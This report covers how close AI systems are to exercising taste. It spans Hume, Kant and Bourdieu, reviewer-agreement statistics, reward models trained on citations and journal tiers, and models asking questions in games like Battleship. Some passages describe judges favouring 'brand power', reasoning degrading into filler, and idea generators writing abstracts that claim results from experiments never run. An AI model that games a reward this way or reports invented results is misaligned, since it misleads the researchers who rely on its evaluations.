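# How close AI systems are to asking good questions, making decisions and curating creative work without human taste

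## What taste means and how well human experts agree

Taste is the ability to tell better from worse, or worthwhile from worthless, when no rule or test can settle the question. A programmer can run a program to see whether it works, but a publisher deciding which novel to accept has no such test. By the eighteenth century, philosophers were arguing about what makes one person's taste better than another's. Statisticians and sociologists have since measured how much people who judge for a living agree with each other.

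Taste matters more in practice now that generative AI can produce text, images, designs and research ideas on request. When drafts take almost no effort to produce, the scarce step is choosing the question, the direction and what to keep. Nguyen (2026), in *Why We Like Things*, an essay on the technology industry's preoccupation with taste, describes a shift in office work from production to selection and curation. She quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who calls taste "a new core skill". How much of this choosing AI can take over depends on what taste means and how well people make these choices.

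### Craft, editing and curation

Craft taste is the judgement of workmanship once the aim and the audience are clear, while editorial taste is the judgement of what to make, keep, cut or publish in the first place. A magazine editor choosing eight short stories from a thousand submissions needs both. Once she has decided to run a ghost story and knows who will read it, she uses craft taste to judge whether the dialogue sounds like speech or the ending comes a page too late. She uses editorial taste to decide whether the magazine should run a ghost story this spring at all, or whether to ask a writer for a piece that nobody has proposed.

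In *AI has taste now, too*, the blogger henryaj separates judgements about form from judgements about content, and gives fashion as an example of the latter. Fashion houses make choices that most people mock but that later appear in ordinary clothing. This kind of editorial taste is hard to measure because the right choice looks wrong to nearly everyone when it is made.

Curation is selecting and arranging items from a larger pool for an audience. It draws on both kinds of taste, but it also requires judging whether the items work together, which neither kind covers. For example, the eight best stories in a pile might all be about a dying parent. Rowe, in *Creation is trivial. Evaluation is not*, separates curation from taste more sharply. He defines curation as choosing among the available options, which a program can do by learning what a person usually picks, and taste as judging whether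 those usual picks deserve repeating. The two can differ because an editor may consistently choose badly.

Scientists use "research taste" to mean the skill of choosing which problems and experiments are worth the effort. TASTE, an August 2026 benchmark from Anthropic Fellows, tests this skill on proposals for AI safety research.

### Three meanings of "without human taste"

A machine could fill the magazine "without human taste" in three different senses, and arguments on the subject often slide from one to another.

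In the plainest sense, "without human taste" means that no person takes part when the choice is made. The program reads the thousand submissions and sends eight to the printer. Human taste may still have shaped everything it does, for instance if its makers trained it on thirty years of the editor's acceptances and rejections. We can measure success by whether she, or equally good editors, would have been content with the eight.

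A much stricter sense of "without human taste" requires that no human preferences entered the training. A chess program can meet this condition, because the rules settle who won and the program can learn from its own games. Stories have no comparable score, and a program that learns language from human writing also learns from reviews, prize lists and people's choices about what was worth printing. The literary scholar Leif Weatherby told Nguyen that language models already incorporate judgements of taste, from works of criticism to the scores that people give a model's answers. In this sense, a model that learned from human writing can never qualify, however little people are involved when it is used.

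In the remaining sense, the machine has its own standards and would prefer some stories on grounds that no human critic holds, or holds yet. Neither of the other senses implies this one. A program that runs with no supervisor may copy its editor's standards, and a program that learned from human choices may develop preferences its trainers never had. An original standard is hard to tell from a mistake, since both show up as disagreement with people.

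### Hume, Kant and Bourdieu

In *Of the Standard of Taste*, the Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the classic answer to whose judgement counts. He grants that beauty lies in the mind of the beholder, yet finds it absurd to rank the poet John Ogilby level with Milton. For Hume, the standard is the joint verdict of critics who combine good sense, delicate perception, practice, wide comparison and freedom from prejudice. On his terms, a machine succeeds if it matches the considered consensus of such critics, rather than the opinion of the crowd or of any one expert. Hume also allows for a critic who is ahead of everyone else, observing that many people with only a faint sense of beauty on their own can appreciate a fine passage once somebody points it out. A machine with standards of its own could earn credit in this way if readers came round to its choices.

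Immanuel Kant did not think a count of opinions could settle whether something is beautiful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology*, a person who calls a thing beautiful claims that everyone ought to agree, without predicting that everyone will. The claim rests on the person's own feeling of pleasure and appeals to a sense that all people share. In *The Critique of Judgement*, Kant adds that no proof from critics' rules can make someone find a poem beautiful, and that a person who lets other people's verdicts decide has given up the autonomy that taste requires. By this standard, an AI system's high agreement with human choices would not by itself show that it has taste. The system would have to respond to a story and put that response forward as one every reader ought to share, and no record of its choices can establish that it has done so.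 Learning from past work would not disqualify it, since Kant thought taste needed examples from the past more than any other talent did.

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu saw the shared sense as the outlook of one class. *Distinction* (Bourdieu, 1984) cites surveys that tie museum visits, concert-going and preferences in books, painting and music closely to schooling, and secondarily to social origin. Bourdieu writes that "taste classifies, and it classifies the classifier," meaning that people's choices reveal their social position. On this account, a machine succeeds when it reproduces the taste of a particular group, so success depends on which group is chosen. *Classes and Classifications* (Bourdieu, 1979) defines taste as an acquired disposition to tell things apart and appreciate them, without needing to know which features distinguish them. Reproducing a group's taste is in one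 respect the easiest of the three standards for a program to meet, because people acquire taste largely through contact with works, much as they learn to recognise faces, and current AI systems are best at learning from many examples. Such a program's choices would reveal the social position of whoever supplied the examples.

Tests of machine taste mostly follow Hume by comparing the machine's verdicts with those of qualified people, so they share the weak points of his essay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* discusses one of these, an apparent circle in which good art is what true critics endorse and true critics are the people who endorse good art. Picking critics by Hume's five marks breaks the circle, but then someone has to judge who has the marks. Hume replied that this is a question of fact, open to evidence. The other weak point is that good critics may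 differ without either being at fault. Hume expected a reader to prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty, and saw nothing to correct in such differences. A test that marks a machine wrong whenever it departs from one critic's choice counts them all as errors.

### How far reviewers agree

Peer review offers the longest record of experts judging work that no rule can settle. A journal's editor sends a manuscript to two or more specialists, who separately advise on whether to publish it. Counting how often they agree gives too rosy a picture, because two reviewers who toss coins will agree half the time. Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement that luck would produce:

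kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement expected by chance depends on how often each reviewer says yes. A kappa of 0 means the reviewers agreed only as often as expected by chance, and 1 means they always agreed.

Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, pooled 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The 26 results reported as kappa had a mean of 0.17 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.21). At that level, two reviewers who each accept half of the manuscripts they read would agree on 58.5% of them, compared with 50% if they tossed coins. The other results, which treat ratings as points on a scale, gave a reliability of 0.34, so about two-thirds of the variation in ratings came from disagreement between reviewers. Larger studies tended to find less agreement, and Bornmann and colleagues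 conclude that reports of high agreement deserve less trust.

Kappa can make agreement look worse than it is when nearly all verdicts fall on one side, because chance agreement is then already high. Two reviewers who each accept 90% of manuscripts will agree on 82% by chance. If they agree on 85%, their kappa is 0.17, the same as for the pair who agreed on 58.5%. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal*, a study of a German medical journal, argues for other statistics for this reason. Reviewers there agreed substantially about acceptance, though not about rejection.

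The objection does not apply to every result. *Editorial Peer Reviewers' Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* covers 2,264 manuscripts at the *Journal of General Internal Medicine*, where 28% of reviews recommended rejection. Although that split is not extreme, kappa for the choice between rejecting and not rejecting was only 0.11. If each reviewer recommended rejection at the overall rate, that kappa would mean two reviewers agreed about 64% of the time, compared with 60% by chance.

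Some of the disagreement among experts comes from how they use rating categories. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026), 48 editors and editorial board members sorted management research ideas into four quality tiers. They chose the same tier barely more often than chance (a kappa of 0.047), but agreement was higher (0.307) on a measure that gives credit for near misses. They roughly agreed on which ideas were better but drew the boundaries between tiers in different places.

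### Two committees, the same papers

Reviewers only advise, and a committee that reads and discusses several reviews might decide more consistently than a single reviewer. The organisers of NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, have twice tested how consistent committee decisions are. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, revisit the experiment they ran as chairs in 2014, when they sent about a tenth of submissions to two independent committees. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, describe a larger repeat in 2021, in which they did not tell the committees that a second copy of the paper existed.

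| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that both committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Split decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Split decisions expected from random choice | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

A different committee would have changed half of the list of accepted papers. By the formula above, both sets of results give a kappa of about a third, roughly double the pooled figure for single journal reviewers, so committees seem more consistent than individuals but still far from consistent. The 2021 share of split decisions could be higher or lower, depending on how some papers are counted. It includes 118 papers as agreements even though their authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews, and without those papers the share rises to 26.6%. Committee members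 had also marked some decisions as able to go either way, and the share fell to 16.0% when Beygelzimer and colleagues stopped counting those as conflicts.

The committees disagreed most about which papers were best. In 2021, one committee chose 29 of the duplicated papers for talks or special notice and the other chose 25, with three papers on both lists, which is only slightly better than chance. This part of their job is the closest to that of the magazine editor, who must find eight in a thousand. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but they reached opposite decisions, so indecision does not explain all of the splits.

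Cortes and Lawrence traced the inconsistency to the reviewers' scores. Their statistical model divides each score into three parts: the quality that all reviewers see in the paper, the reviewer's general leniency or severity, and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. After they removed leniency, the shared and personal parts were almost equal in size, so about half of a typical score reflected an opinion that the other reviewers did not share. Among 414 accepted papers, scores had no detectable relation to citations seven years later, but among rejected papers, higher scores went with more citations. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. The claim about good papers is less certain than the claim about poor ones, because citations are a rough measure of worth and a relation is harder to detect among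 papers that all scored well.

They also warn against pursuing consistency for its own sake. Two committees that accepted papers by the length of their reference lists would agree closely but make bad decisions. When errors are unavoidable, it helps if committees make different ones, because if one committee misjudges an unusual paper, the next may judge it more fairly.

### Why experts fail to predict hits

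Editors also answer to audiences, so one could try to get around expert disagreement by asking which choices went on to succeed. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) reported the Music Lab experiment, which tested how far success follows from quality. On a website, 14,341 visitors, most of them from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands, while others also saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this second group into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting from zero, so that each song's popularity developed separately in each world.

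Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among visitors who chose alone, and a song's share of downloads varied more between worlds than between separate groups of independent visitors. Both effects grew when the researchers repeated the experiment with the songs listed in order of popularity. They measured a song's quality by its success among the independent visitors. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, reversed the true popularity ranking, and for most songs the false popularity became real over time.

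Salganik and colleagues infer that even competent judges who know what people like fail to predict hits, because buyers copy one another and small early differences grow. Their market was small and its visitors could not talk to each other. They expect the effect to be stronger in real markets, where advertising and critics' praise also influence buyers. If they are right, sales are a poor test of taste. An editor who turned down a future bestseller may have been right about the book, and a program that judged every manuscript perfectly would still miss many of the hits. Sales give some indication of quality at the extremes but very little in the wide middle, where an editor has to find most of an issue.

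### What a perfect judge would score

Since categories and sales both mislead, many tests of machine taste compare works in pairs. A researcher asks a human expert which of two stories is better, then gives the same pair to a judge model, an AI model that scores or compares pieces of work. Pairwise agreement is how often the model and the expert pick the same one, and guessing gives 50%. Pairwise agreement means little without the human agreement rate, which is how often two human experts pick the same item. That rate can be low even among people who know the work well. When Beygelzimer and colleagues surveyed NeurIPS authors in 2021, co-authors disagreed about which of their joint papers was better roughly a third of the time, a human agreement rate of about 67%.

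Disagreement between experts also limits how high a machine can score. If there is a true preference for every pair of stories, and two editors each find it 87% of the time with independent errors, they are both right 75.7% of the time (0.87 × 0.87) and both wrong 1.7% of the time (0.13 × 0.13). They therefore agree about 77% of the time. A flawless machine scored against the first editor's choices would get 87%, because it would disagree with her whenever she was wrong.

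On these assumptions, a model that scores 77% against one editor's choices is as good as a second editor, and one that scores 80% is better than either, since it finds the true preference about 90% of the time. The highest score a perfect judge could expect against one expert depends on how often the experts agree. If two equally good experts agree a share *a* of the time, each finds the true preference with probability (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2, which is also the perfect judge's expected score against either of them. The co-authors agreed 67% of the time, so a perfect judge could expect to score about 79% against any one of them. Better labels raise this ceiling. Against the majority vote of three editors who each find the true preference 87% of the time, a perfect judge would score about 95%.

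All of this depends on the two assumptions, and either can fail. Editors who went to the same schools and admire the same writers will make some of the same mistakes. If two editors shared every error, they would always agree but be right only 87% of the time, and a model that had learned both their insights and their errors would score higher on the test than the flawless judge. The other assumption, that a true preference exists, fails where editors have Hume's blameless differences in taste. If 54% of pairs have a clear winner and editors divide evenly by temperament on the other 46%, two editors again agree 77% of the time, but no general judge can expect to agree with either of them more often than that.

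Asking the same editor twice helps to separate these cases. If her disagreements with colleagues are slips, she will contradict herself on a second reading about as often as she contradicts them. If they come from settled personal taste, she will repeat her choices, and a program that has learned her preferences can predict them much better than any general judge could. Shared errors are harder to find, because neither a second reading nor more editors of the same background will expose them. Finding them takes judges from other backgrounds, or the many years and countries over which Hume thought reputations settle.

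## How models learn to judge from records of human choices

The pairs used to test a judge model can also train one. Suppose the magazine editor had kept a record of several thousand pairs of submissions and which story she preferred in each. Researchers could train a language model on those pairs until its choices matched hers. Few editors keep such records, so researchers look for fields where people have already sorted large amounts of work for their own reasons. Science is a good source because citations and journal acceptances have sorted millions of papers. In 2026, two research teams trained models on these records to see whether the models would acquire research taste.

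### From choices to scores

Training starts with pairs worth comparing. Setting a ghost story against a gardening column mostly reveals whether the editor wants ghosts or gardens, so it helps if the two items share an aim and an audience. Once someone has recorded a choice for each pair, a program gives every item a score and adjusts the scores until they predict the choices. The usual formula comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952:

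P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB)))

Here sA and sB are the two scores and exp is the exponential function. Items with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A score gap of 1 gives the higher-scored item a 73% chance, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten to every score would not change the probabilities. In the earlier example, each editor found the true preference 87% of the time, which would correspond to a gap of about 1.9.

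Fitting begins with arbitrary scores. For each recorded pair, the program calculates the probability the formula gave to the editor's actual choice, then nudges both scores to make that choice more likely. The nudge is bigger when the formula gave the choice a lower probability. If story A scores 1 point higher than story B and she picks A, the formula had given that choice 73%, so the nudge is proportional to the missing 27%. If she picks B, the nudge is proportional to 73% and goes the other way. The scores settle when the nudges cancel out across all the pairs.

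Scores fitted this way exist only for stories in the record. A reward model replaces the list of scores with a neural network that takes a story and produces a number. Training adjusts the network instead of the individual scores, so it can then score a story that nobody has compared with anything. It is called a reward model because it is usually then used to reward another model for producing work that scores well. Before that, its makers test it on pairs they held back from training and count how often it gives the higher score to the item that people picked. They have to make sure no story appears in both sets, because the model may have learned during training how that story fared.

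The formula puts all items on a single line from worse to better, so it handles divided opinion badly. If half the editors love ghost stories and the other half hate them, ghost stories will win about half their comparisons. They will get the same score as bland stories that nobody minds, and the scores alone don't show which of the two divides people.

Scientists often disagree too. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, found that quantum researchers sometimes preferred opposite proposals from the same pair. In their method, a model rates every proposal on six criteria, including novelty, generality and depth. The ratings are the same for everyone, but each researcher has their own weights for the criteria. In an invented example, proposal A is 2 points ahead on novelty and proposal B is 2 points ahead on generality.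 A researcher with weights of 0.5 for novelty and 0.2 for generality gives A a lead of 0.6, which the method converts to a 65% chance of choosing A. Someone with those two weights swapped would choose A 35% of the time.

Fan and colleagues model each researcher's preferences by starting with average weights, learned from signals of how a whole field received past work, and then adjusting them for that researcher. They also add rules for preferences that no fixed set of weights can express. In their tests, 15 comparisons per researcher were enough to recover opposing preferences. Under this approach, a judge trained on pooled records gives a reasonable first guess about a person's preferences, which then needs correcting.

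### Scoring models and reasoning judges

A scoring reward model reads one item at a time and returns a number. Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, built one that reads a research goal and an idea for reaching it, then predicts which of five citation classes the resulting paper fell into. The classes run from almost no citations a year to 40 or more. Their model chose the right class 48.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5 without special training and about 20% for guessing. Scoring is practical for ranking large numbers of submissions because the model reads each one only once.

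A reasoning judge reads two items together, writes a comparison and then picks a winner. This lets it weigh the items directly against each other, and a person can read its reasons, though these may not be what produced the choice. Comparing every pair among a thousand submissions would take 499,500 readings, but a knockout tournament needs far fewer.

Researchers often train reasoning judges by reinforcement learning. The model attempts the same pair several times and earns a reward for each correct pick. Training then makes it more likely to write the kind of reasoning that came before correct picks, so people don't have to supply the reasons. Direct fine-tuning is simpler. It trains an existing model further on a narrower set of examples, which in this case contain the items and the right answer but no reasoning.

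Language models often favour whichever item they read first, so many researchers ask about each pair twice, once in each order, and count the pair as correct only if the model is right both times. Under this rule, a model that guesses at random scores 25% on average, and one that always picks the first item scores 0%. The usual rule gives half credit when the model is right in only one order, so it produces a score at least as high as the strict rule does.

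### Learning from citations

Scientific Judge is a family of reasoning models trained to predict which of two papers gets more citations. Its developers started with 2.1 million papers from 2024 or earlier in the main preprint archive for physics, mathematics and computer science. They paired papers from the same subfield and about the same date, and marked the more-cited paper in each pair as preferred. They kept a pair only if the gap was at least eight citations and at least 30% of the higher count, which left 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics. The model reads the titles, abstracts and dates, writes out its reasoning and picks one paper. It receives a reward of 1 for picking the more-cited paper and 0 for picking the other.

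The table shows results under the strict two-order rule for a version built on Qwen3-30B, an open model made by Alibaba. For the mathematics and physics rows, the developers trained a separate copy on computer science papers only.

| Test pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Papers from the training period, kept out of training | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
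| Mathematics, after training on computer science only | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Physics, after training on computer science only | 64.4% | 70.9% |
| Biology preprints | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| Review scores at a machine learning conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |

The gains from training are strong on later papers and weaker on unfamiliar fields. On pairs of 2025 papers released after the underlying model, which could not have been in its original training data, accuracy still rose from 69.6% to 81.4%. Training on computer science added 9.3 points in computer science, 6.5 in physics and 3.4 in mathematics, and even the version trained on every field in the archive gained only 5.6 points on biology. Some of what the judge learned applies across fields, but much of it is specific to the field that supplied the labels.

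The review-score figure is the highest in the table and the easiest to overinterpret. The developers dropped papers on which reviewers disagreed or lacked confidence, then paired papers from the top tenth of the ratings with papers from the bottom tenth. The typical gap within a pair was 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. Most reviewers could tell such papers apart, so the figure gives little idea of how well the judge would do on papers with middling ratings, where committees do much of their work.

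The developers then used a smaller version of the judge, with 4 billion parameters, as the reward model for a second system, Scientific Thinker. They gave it the titles and abstracts of 4,000 highly cited papers from early 2025 and asked it to propose follow-up ideas. The judge compared the proposals with one another, and training rewarded the winning ideas. A panel of three other language models then chose between an idea from the trained system and one from the system before training. The panel chose the trained system's idea 81.5% of the time, and 83.0% of the time when the starting papers came from after the training period.

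Citations explain only part of that gain. When the developers repeated the training with a judge that had never trained on citations, the panel still preferred the resulting ideas 73.0% of the time, or 70.5% with later starting papers. Most of the rise above 50% therefore came from rewarding ideas that appeal to a language model, and citation training added 8.5 to 12.5 points. Scientific Thinker beat GPT-5.2 and GLM-5, two much stronger general models, in 61.0% and 58.5% of comparisons, but won only 43.0% against Gemini 3 Pro. All three were also panel judges.

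### Learning from journal decisions

Citations arrive years after the work, and they reflect the fame of its topic as well as the quality of its idea. Gong and colleagues instead labelled each paper by the journal that published it, which is an earlier judgement. For each of eight social sciences, experts sorted journals into four tiers: exceptional, strong, fair and limited. A language model then summarised each article in a pitch of 120 to 150 words that gave its question, approach and claimed contribution but left out the results, the journal and the authors' names. Gong and colleagues fine-tuned models directly on a few thousand pitches per field, with the journal's tier as the right answer, and tested them on unseen pitches spread evenly over the four tiers, so guessing would score 25%.

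The best model in each field placed between 55.0% of pitches (public administration) and 85.5% (psychology) in the right tier. Management is the only field in which people attempted the same task:

| Judge, management pitches | Right tier |
|---|---|
| Best fine-tuned model | 59.2% |
| Majority vote of journal editors and board members | 41.6% |
| Majority vote of junior researchers | 40.8% |
| Average editor or board member | 36.2% |
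| Average of eleven leading general models, March 2026 | 31.1% |

The winning model was Qwen3-4B, a small open model that takes about an hour to fine-tune on a single graphics processor. Models with greater general ability still scored lower. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the eleven, reached 38.8%, and GPT-5.5, which Gong and colleagues added in May 2026, reached 27.1%.

The fine-tuned model's lead over the experts is real, but it partly reflects what the two had to work with. Each editor rated about eight pitches, so a majority usually meant two people out of three, and the vote covers only the 89 of 120 pitches that produced a clear winner. Gong and colleagues asked the editors how good the idea was, while the answer key recorded where the article had appeared. The fine-tuned model had seen thousands of examples labeled that way.

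Much of the fine-tuned model's advantage came from placing the boundaries between tiers correctly, which was also where the editors disagreed most. Six of the eleven general models never used the lowest tier, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches into a single tier. The general models did far better when Gong and colleagues dropped the tiers and asked only which of two pitches was better. Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the pitch from the higher tier 77.3% of the time and GPT-5.2 did so 78.7% of the time, against 84.3% for a fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1 and 76.0% for GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning. The lead from fine-tuning was more than 20 points on tiers but about 6 on pairs, so the general models could already order most pitches correctly but lacked the field's grading scale.

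The fine-tuned models' confidence was also a better guide to accuracy than the editors' confidence, which bore no reliable relation to it. Across the eight fields, the models were correct on an average of 94.6% of the tenth of pitches they were most confident about. Gong and colleagues therefore propose that the model decide the clear cases and people read the rest.

### When reinforcement learning helps

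Gong and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a model to reason before naming a tier. It scored only 40.3% on the management pitches, while every directly fine-tuned model scored between 55.0% and 59.2%. The researchers suggest that this kind of judgement is tacit, so putting it into words makes it worse. However, Scientific Judge also learned by reinforcement learning, and it gained at least 13 points on its main test.

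The two results conflict less than they seem to, because they rest on different comparisons. Scientific Judge's gains are measured against the same model with no special training. By that measure, reinforcement learning helped in management too, since the small untrained models there scored between 22.5% and 26.7%. Gong and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with direct fine-tuning, which did better.

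The settings also differ. Scientific Judge learned from 720,341 pairs, compared with a few thousand pitches in management. It also only had to predict which of two papers would do better, a question that can be reasoned about. The exact line a field draws between "fair" and "strong" is closer to a local custom, which a model learns more easily from examples than from reasoning.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) compares direct fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on the same data. The models read two ideas for the same research goal and predict which scored higher on a published benchmark. Because a test can settle the answer, the task measures forecasting more than taste. On pairs drawn from the same source as the training data, direct fine-tuning reached 77.1% under the strict rule, and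 the best version with reinforcement learning reached 72.7%. On ideas from other fields, the best reinforcement-learning version led by 49.1% to 45.7%. It also led on a test set built by another team, by 67.5% to 63.4%.

Direct fine-tuning seems to be the better way to learn one set of conventions, while reinforcement learning may carry over slightly better to new material. Its lead there was only about 4 points, and some reinforcement-learning versions did worse than direct fine-tuning even on the outside tests. The written reasoning may not explain this lead. In the version that did best on both outside tests, the reasoning shrank during training to thin remarks, such as that one idea was "more recent" when neither carried a date. Another version stopped writing reasons, and after Mule and colleagues penalised short answers, it repeated the same three or four sentences before choosing.

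### Predicting reception or recognising merit

The strongest objection to calling any of this taste is that the labels record what a field rewarded. A citation judge is trained to predict which paper collected more citations, so it can learn to favour anything that attracts them, including a famous name. In one test pair from 2025, Scientific Judge correctly chose Google's report on its Gemini 2.5 models over a paper about extracting structured information from documents, and its written reasoning cited the report's "brand power". In another pair it chose a report on a new language model over a formally verified method for teaching machines to follow logical rules, and its developers counted it a strength that the model had not overvalued rigour in a small subfield. Both answers are right about citations, but the reasons given for them describe the papers' audience rather than the work.

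To address part of this objection, the developers built 541 pairs in which both papers had the same computer scientist as an author and came out in the same subfield and quarter, and another 245 pairs on closely similar topics. Training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 points on both sets, so neither an author's reputation nor the popularity of a broad topic can explain everything the judge learned.

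Kale and colleagues think the comparison is still unfair, because the two papers in a pair pursue different goals and the judge can respond to how an abstract phrases its results. Their scoring model compares ideas under a stated goal, with the results removed. This is fairer, but the labels are still citations. Small fine-tuned models also beat the same models without fine-tuning on *SciImpact* (2026), a benchmark that covers awards, patents, media coverage and the reuse of code and data as well as citations, but all of these measures still record how people received the work.

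The combined choices of thousands of scientists arguably come closer to Hume's joint verdict of critics than any one reviewer's opinion does. Gong and colleagues make a version of this argument, that journals collectively encode a judgement no single reviewer can put into words. Their results give it some support, since a model trained on the collective record predicts that record better than individual editors do. But Hume required critics to be free of prejudice and their verdicts to last, and journal and citation records guarantee neither. Gong and colleagues warn that their models may inherit a bias towards incremental work and established schools of thought.

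Citation labels are particularly weak at identifying papers whose influence takes time to appear. The citations for the 2025 test papers were counted in July 2026, when the oldest papers had been out for about a year and a half and the youngest for less than eight months. In a record like this, a paper that its field ignored for ten years and then built on would be labelled the worse of its pair, and training would reward the judge for making the same mistake. Scientific Judge's developers acknowledge this and suggest modelling how citations grow over time. That would help with papers whose early citations resemble those of earlier slow starters. It would help little with a paper unlike anything before it, and gifted editors earn their reputations by recognizing such papers.

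Journal decisions avoid the delay but become outdated. Gong and colleagues trained one model on management articles from 2015 to 2020. It scored 46.7% on articles from after June 2025, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on recent articles. The older version rated too many pitches as exceptional because competition for places in the best journals had grown. Some of the smaller models had also learned wording as much as substance. When Gong and colleagues cut the pitches to a short statement of the idea, the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 lost about 6 points, but the smaller GPT-4.1-nano fell from 57.5% to 33.3%.

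Every pitch in these tests came from an article that a journal had accepted. An editor with a thousand submissions spends most of her time on work that nobody will publish, and a model trained on published articles has no examples of that work. Research taste also involves choosing between ideas before the work is done. The pitches come closer to this than finished papers do because they leave out the results, but they come from articles written after the results were known.

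The evidence is weakest for the ideas that Scientific Thinker proposed. The developers had a panel of language models grade them by predicting which of two imagined papers would collect more citations. The panel was right for 84.4% of the pairs of real papers, but imagined papers have no citations to check against. In one case, Gemini 3 Pro explained its vote by calling the winning proposal more elegant and "better-branded".

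The proposals are also written as finished abstracts, so they report experiments that never took place. One claims that MarketFlow, a financial reasoning system that nobody has built, reduces errors and costs less to run than its rivals. Training on real abstracts probably teaches the judge to favour confident results, which would reward a system trained against it for inventing them. The developers did not test any of the ideas, but they suggest testing a sample in future work.

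## Asking questions and choosing which problems to pursue

The judges in the previous section mostly ranked finished work, but a researcher has to choose before there are any results. She first decides which problem deserves months of effort, then what to ask next within it, much as a doctor decides which test to order. There is a mathematical theory of choosing the next question, and the best language models now do it well in simple games. In the few tests that exist, models have done much worse at choosing problems, for which there is no such theory.

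### Measuring how much a question tells you

The usual measure of a question is its expected information gain, which is how much the answer will reduce the asker's uncertainty on average. The unit is the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. If a yes/no question has probability p of getting a yes, and the answer is always correct, then:

expected information gain = −p log2(p) − (1 − p) log2(1 − p)

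Suppose someone has secretly picked one of eight animals, each equally likely, and four of them are mammals. Asking whether it is a mammal gives 1 bit of information, and three questions that each halve the list will always find the animal. Asking whether it is the penguin gives only 0.54 bits on average. A yes identifies the animal and gives 3 bits, but seven times in eight the answer is no, which rules out one animal and gives 0.19 bits. A player who guesses one animal at a time needs 4.4 questions on average.

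An ideal questioner gives every possibility a probability, updates the probabilities after each answer and then asks the question with the highest expected information gain. Unreliable answers lower the gain. If one answer in ten is wrong, even a question that splits the possibilities in half yields only 0.53 bits.

### Language models in guessing games

*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) compared people with language models in a version of Battleship. The player searches an eight-by-eight grid for four hidden ships, with up to 40 shots and up to 15 yes/no questions to a partner who can see the whole board. The researchers assumed that one answer in ten is wrong, so a question can provide at most 0.53 bits of information on average. The targeting score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when players hit ships without wasting shots.

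| Player | Bits per question | Questions with nothing to gain | Targeting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (42 online recruits) | 0.351 | 2.8% | 0.615 |
| Llama 4 Scout, a small model | 0.242 | 18.5% | 0.367 |
| GPT-4o | 0.296 | 14.6% | 0.450 |
| GPT-5 | 0.470 | 0.2% | 0.716 |
| Llama 4 Scout, program picks the questions | 0.469 | 0.2% | 0.393 |
| Llama 4 Scout, program also picks the shots and when to ask | 0.490 | 0.0% | 0.764 |

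GPT-5's questions reached 89% of the ceiling, compared with 66% for people, who were ordinary players rather than specialists. Llama 4 Scout's questions matched GPT-5's once a program had it suggest several and picked the one with the highest expected gain. Its targeting score hardly changed, because it still could not turn the answers into good shots, and it overtook GPT-5 only when the program also chose the shots. Another program, which asked no questions and always fired at the square most likely to be a hit, scored 0.614, about the same as the people.

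Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, found the same separation in Twenty Questions. They gave several models an identical finished dialogue, and stronger models named the hidden object more reliably than weaker ones. In their larger test, which used puzzles missing some necessary facts, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash almost always noticed that facts were missing but underestimated how many. When a logic puzzle lacked two facts, models guessed too low about four times as often as too high, and no model requested exactly the right facts more than 40% of the time. In Twenty Questions, models quickly ruled out most candidates and then struggled to tell the last few apart. *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?* (2026) reports a similar decline as the options narrow, even for models with stronger reasoning.

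Newer models still differ in how efficiently they ask questions. In *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), six models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, had to find a hidden article with only as many questions as perfect halving requires. Two of them opened with questions that covered about a fifth of the candidates instead of half, and lost a quarter of a bit per round. The only models to gain a full bit per question had switched, in the larger games, to asking about the spelling of the subject's name. These questions were the most efficient because the alphabet can split any list evenly, but they were also among the least interesting.

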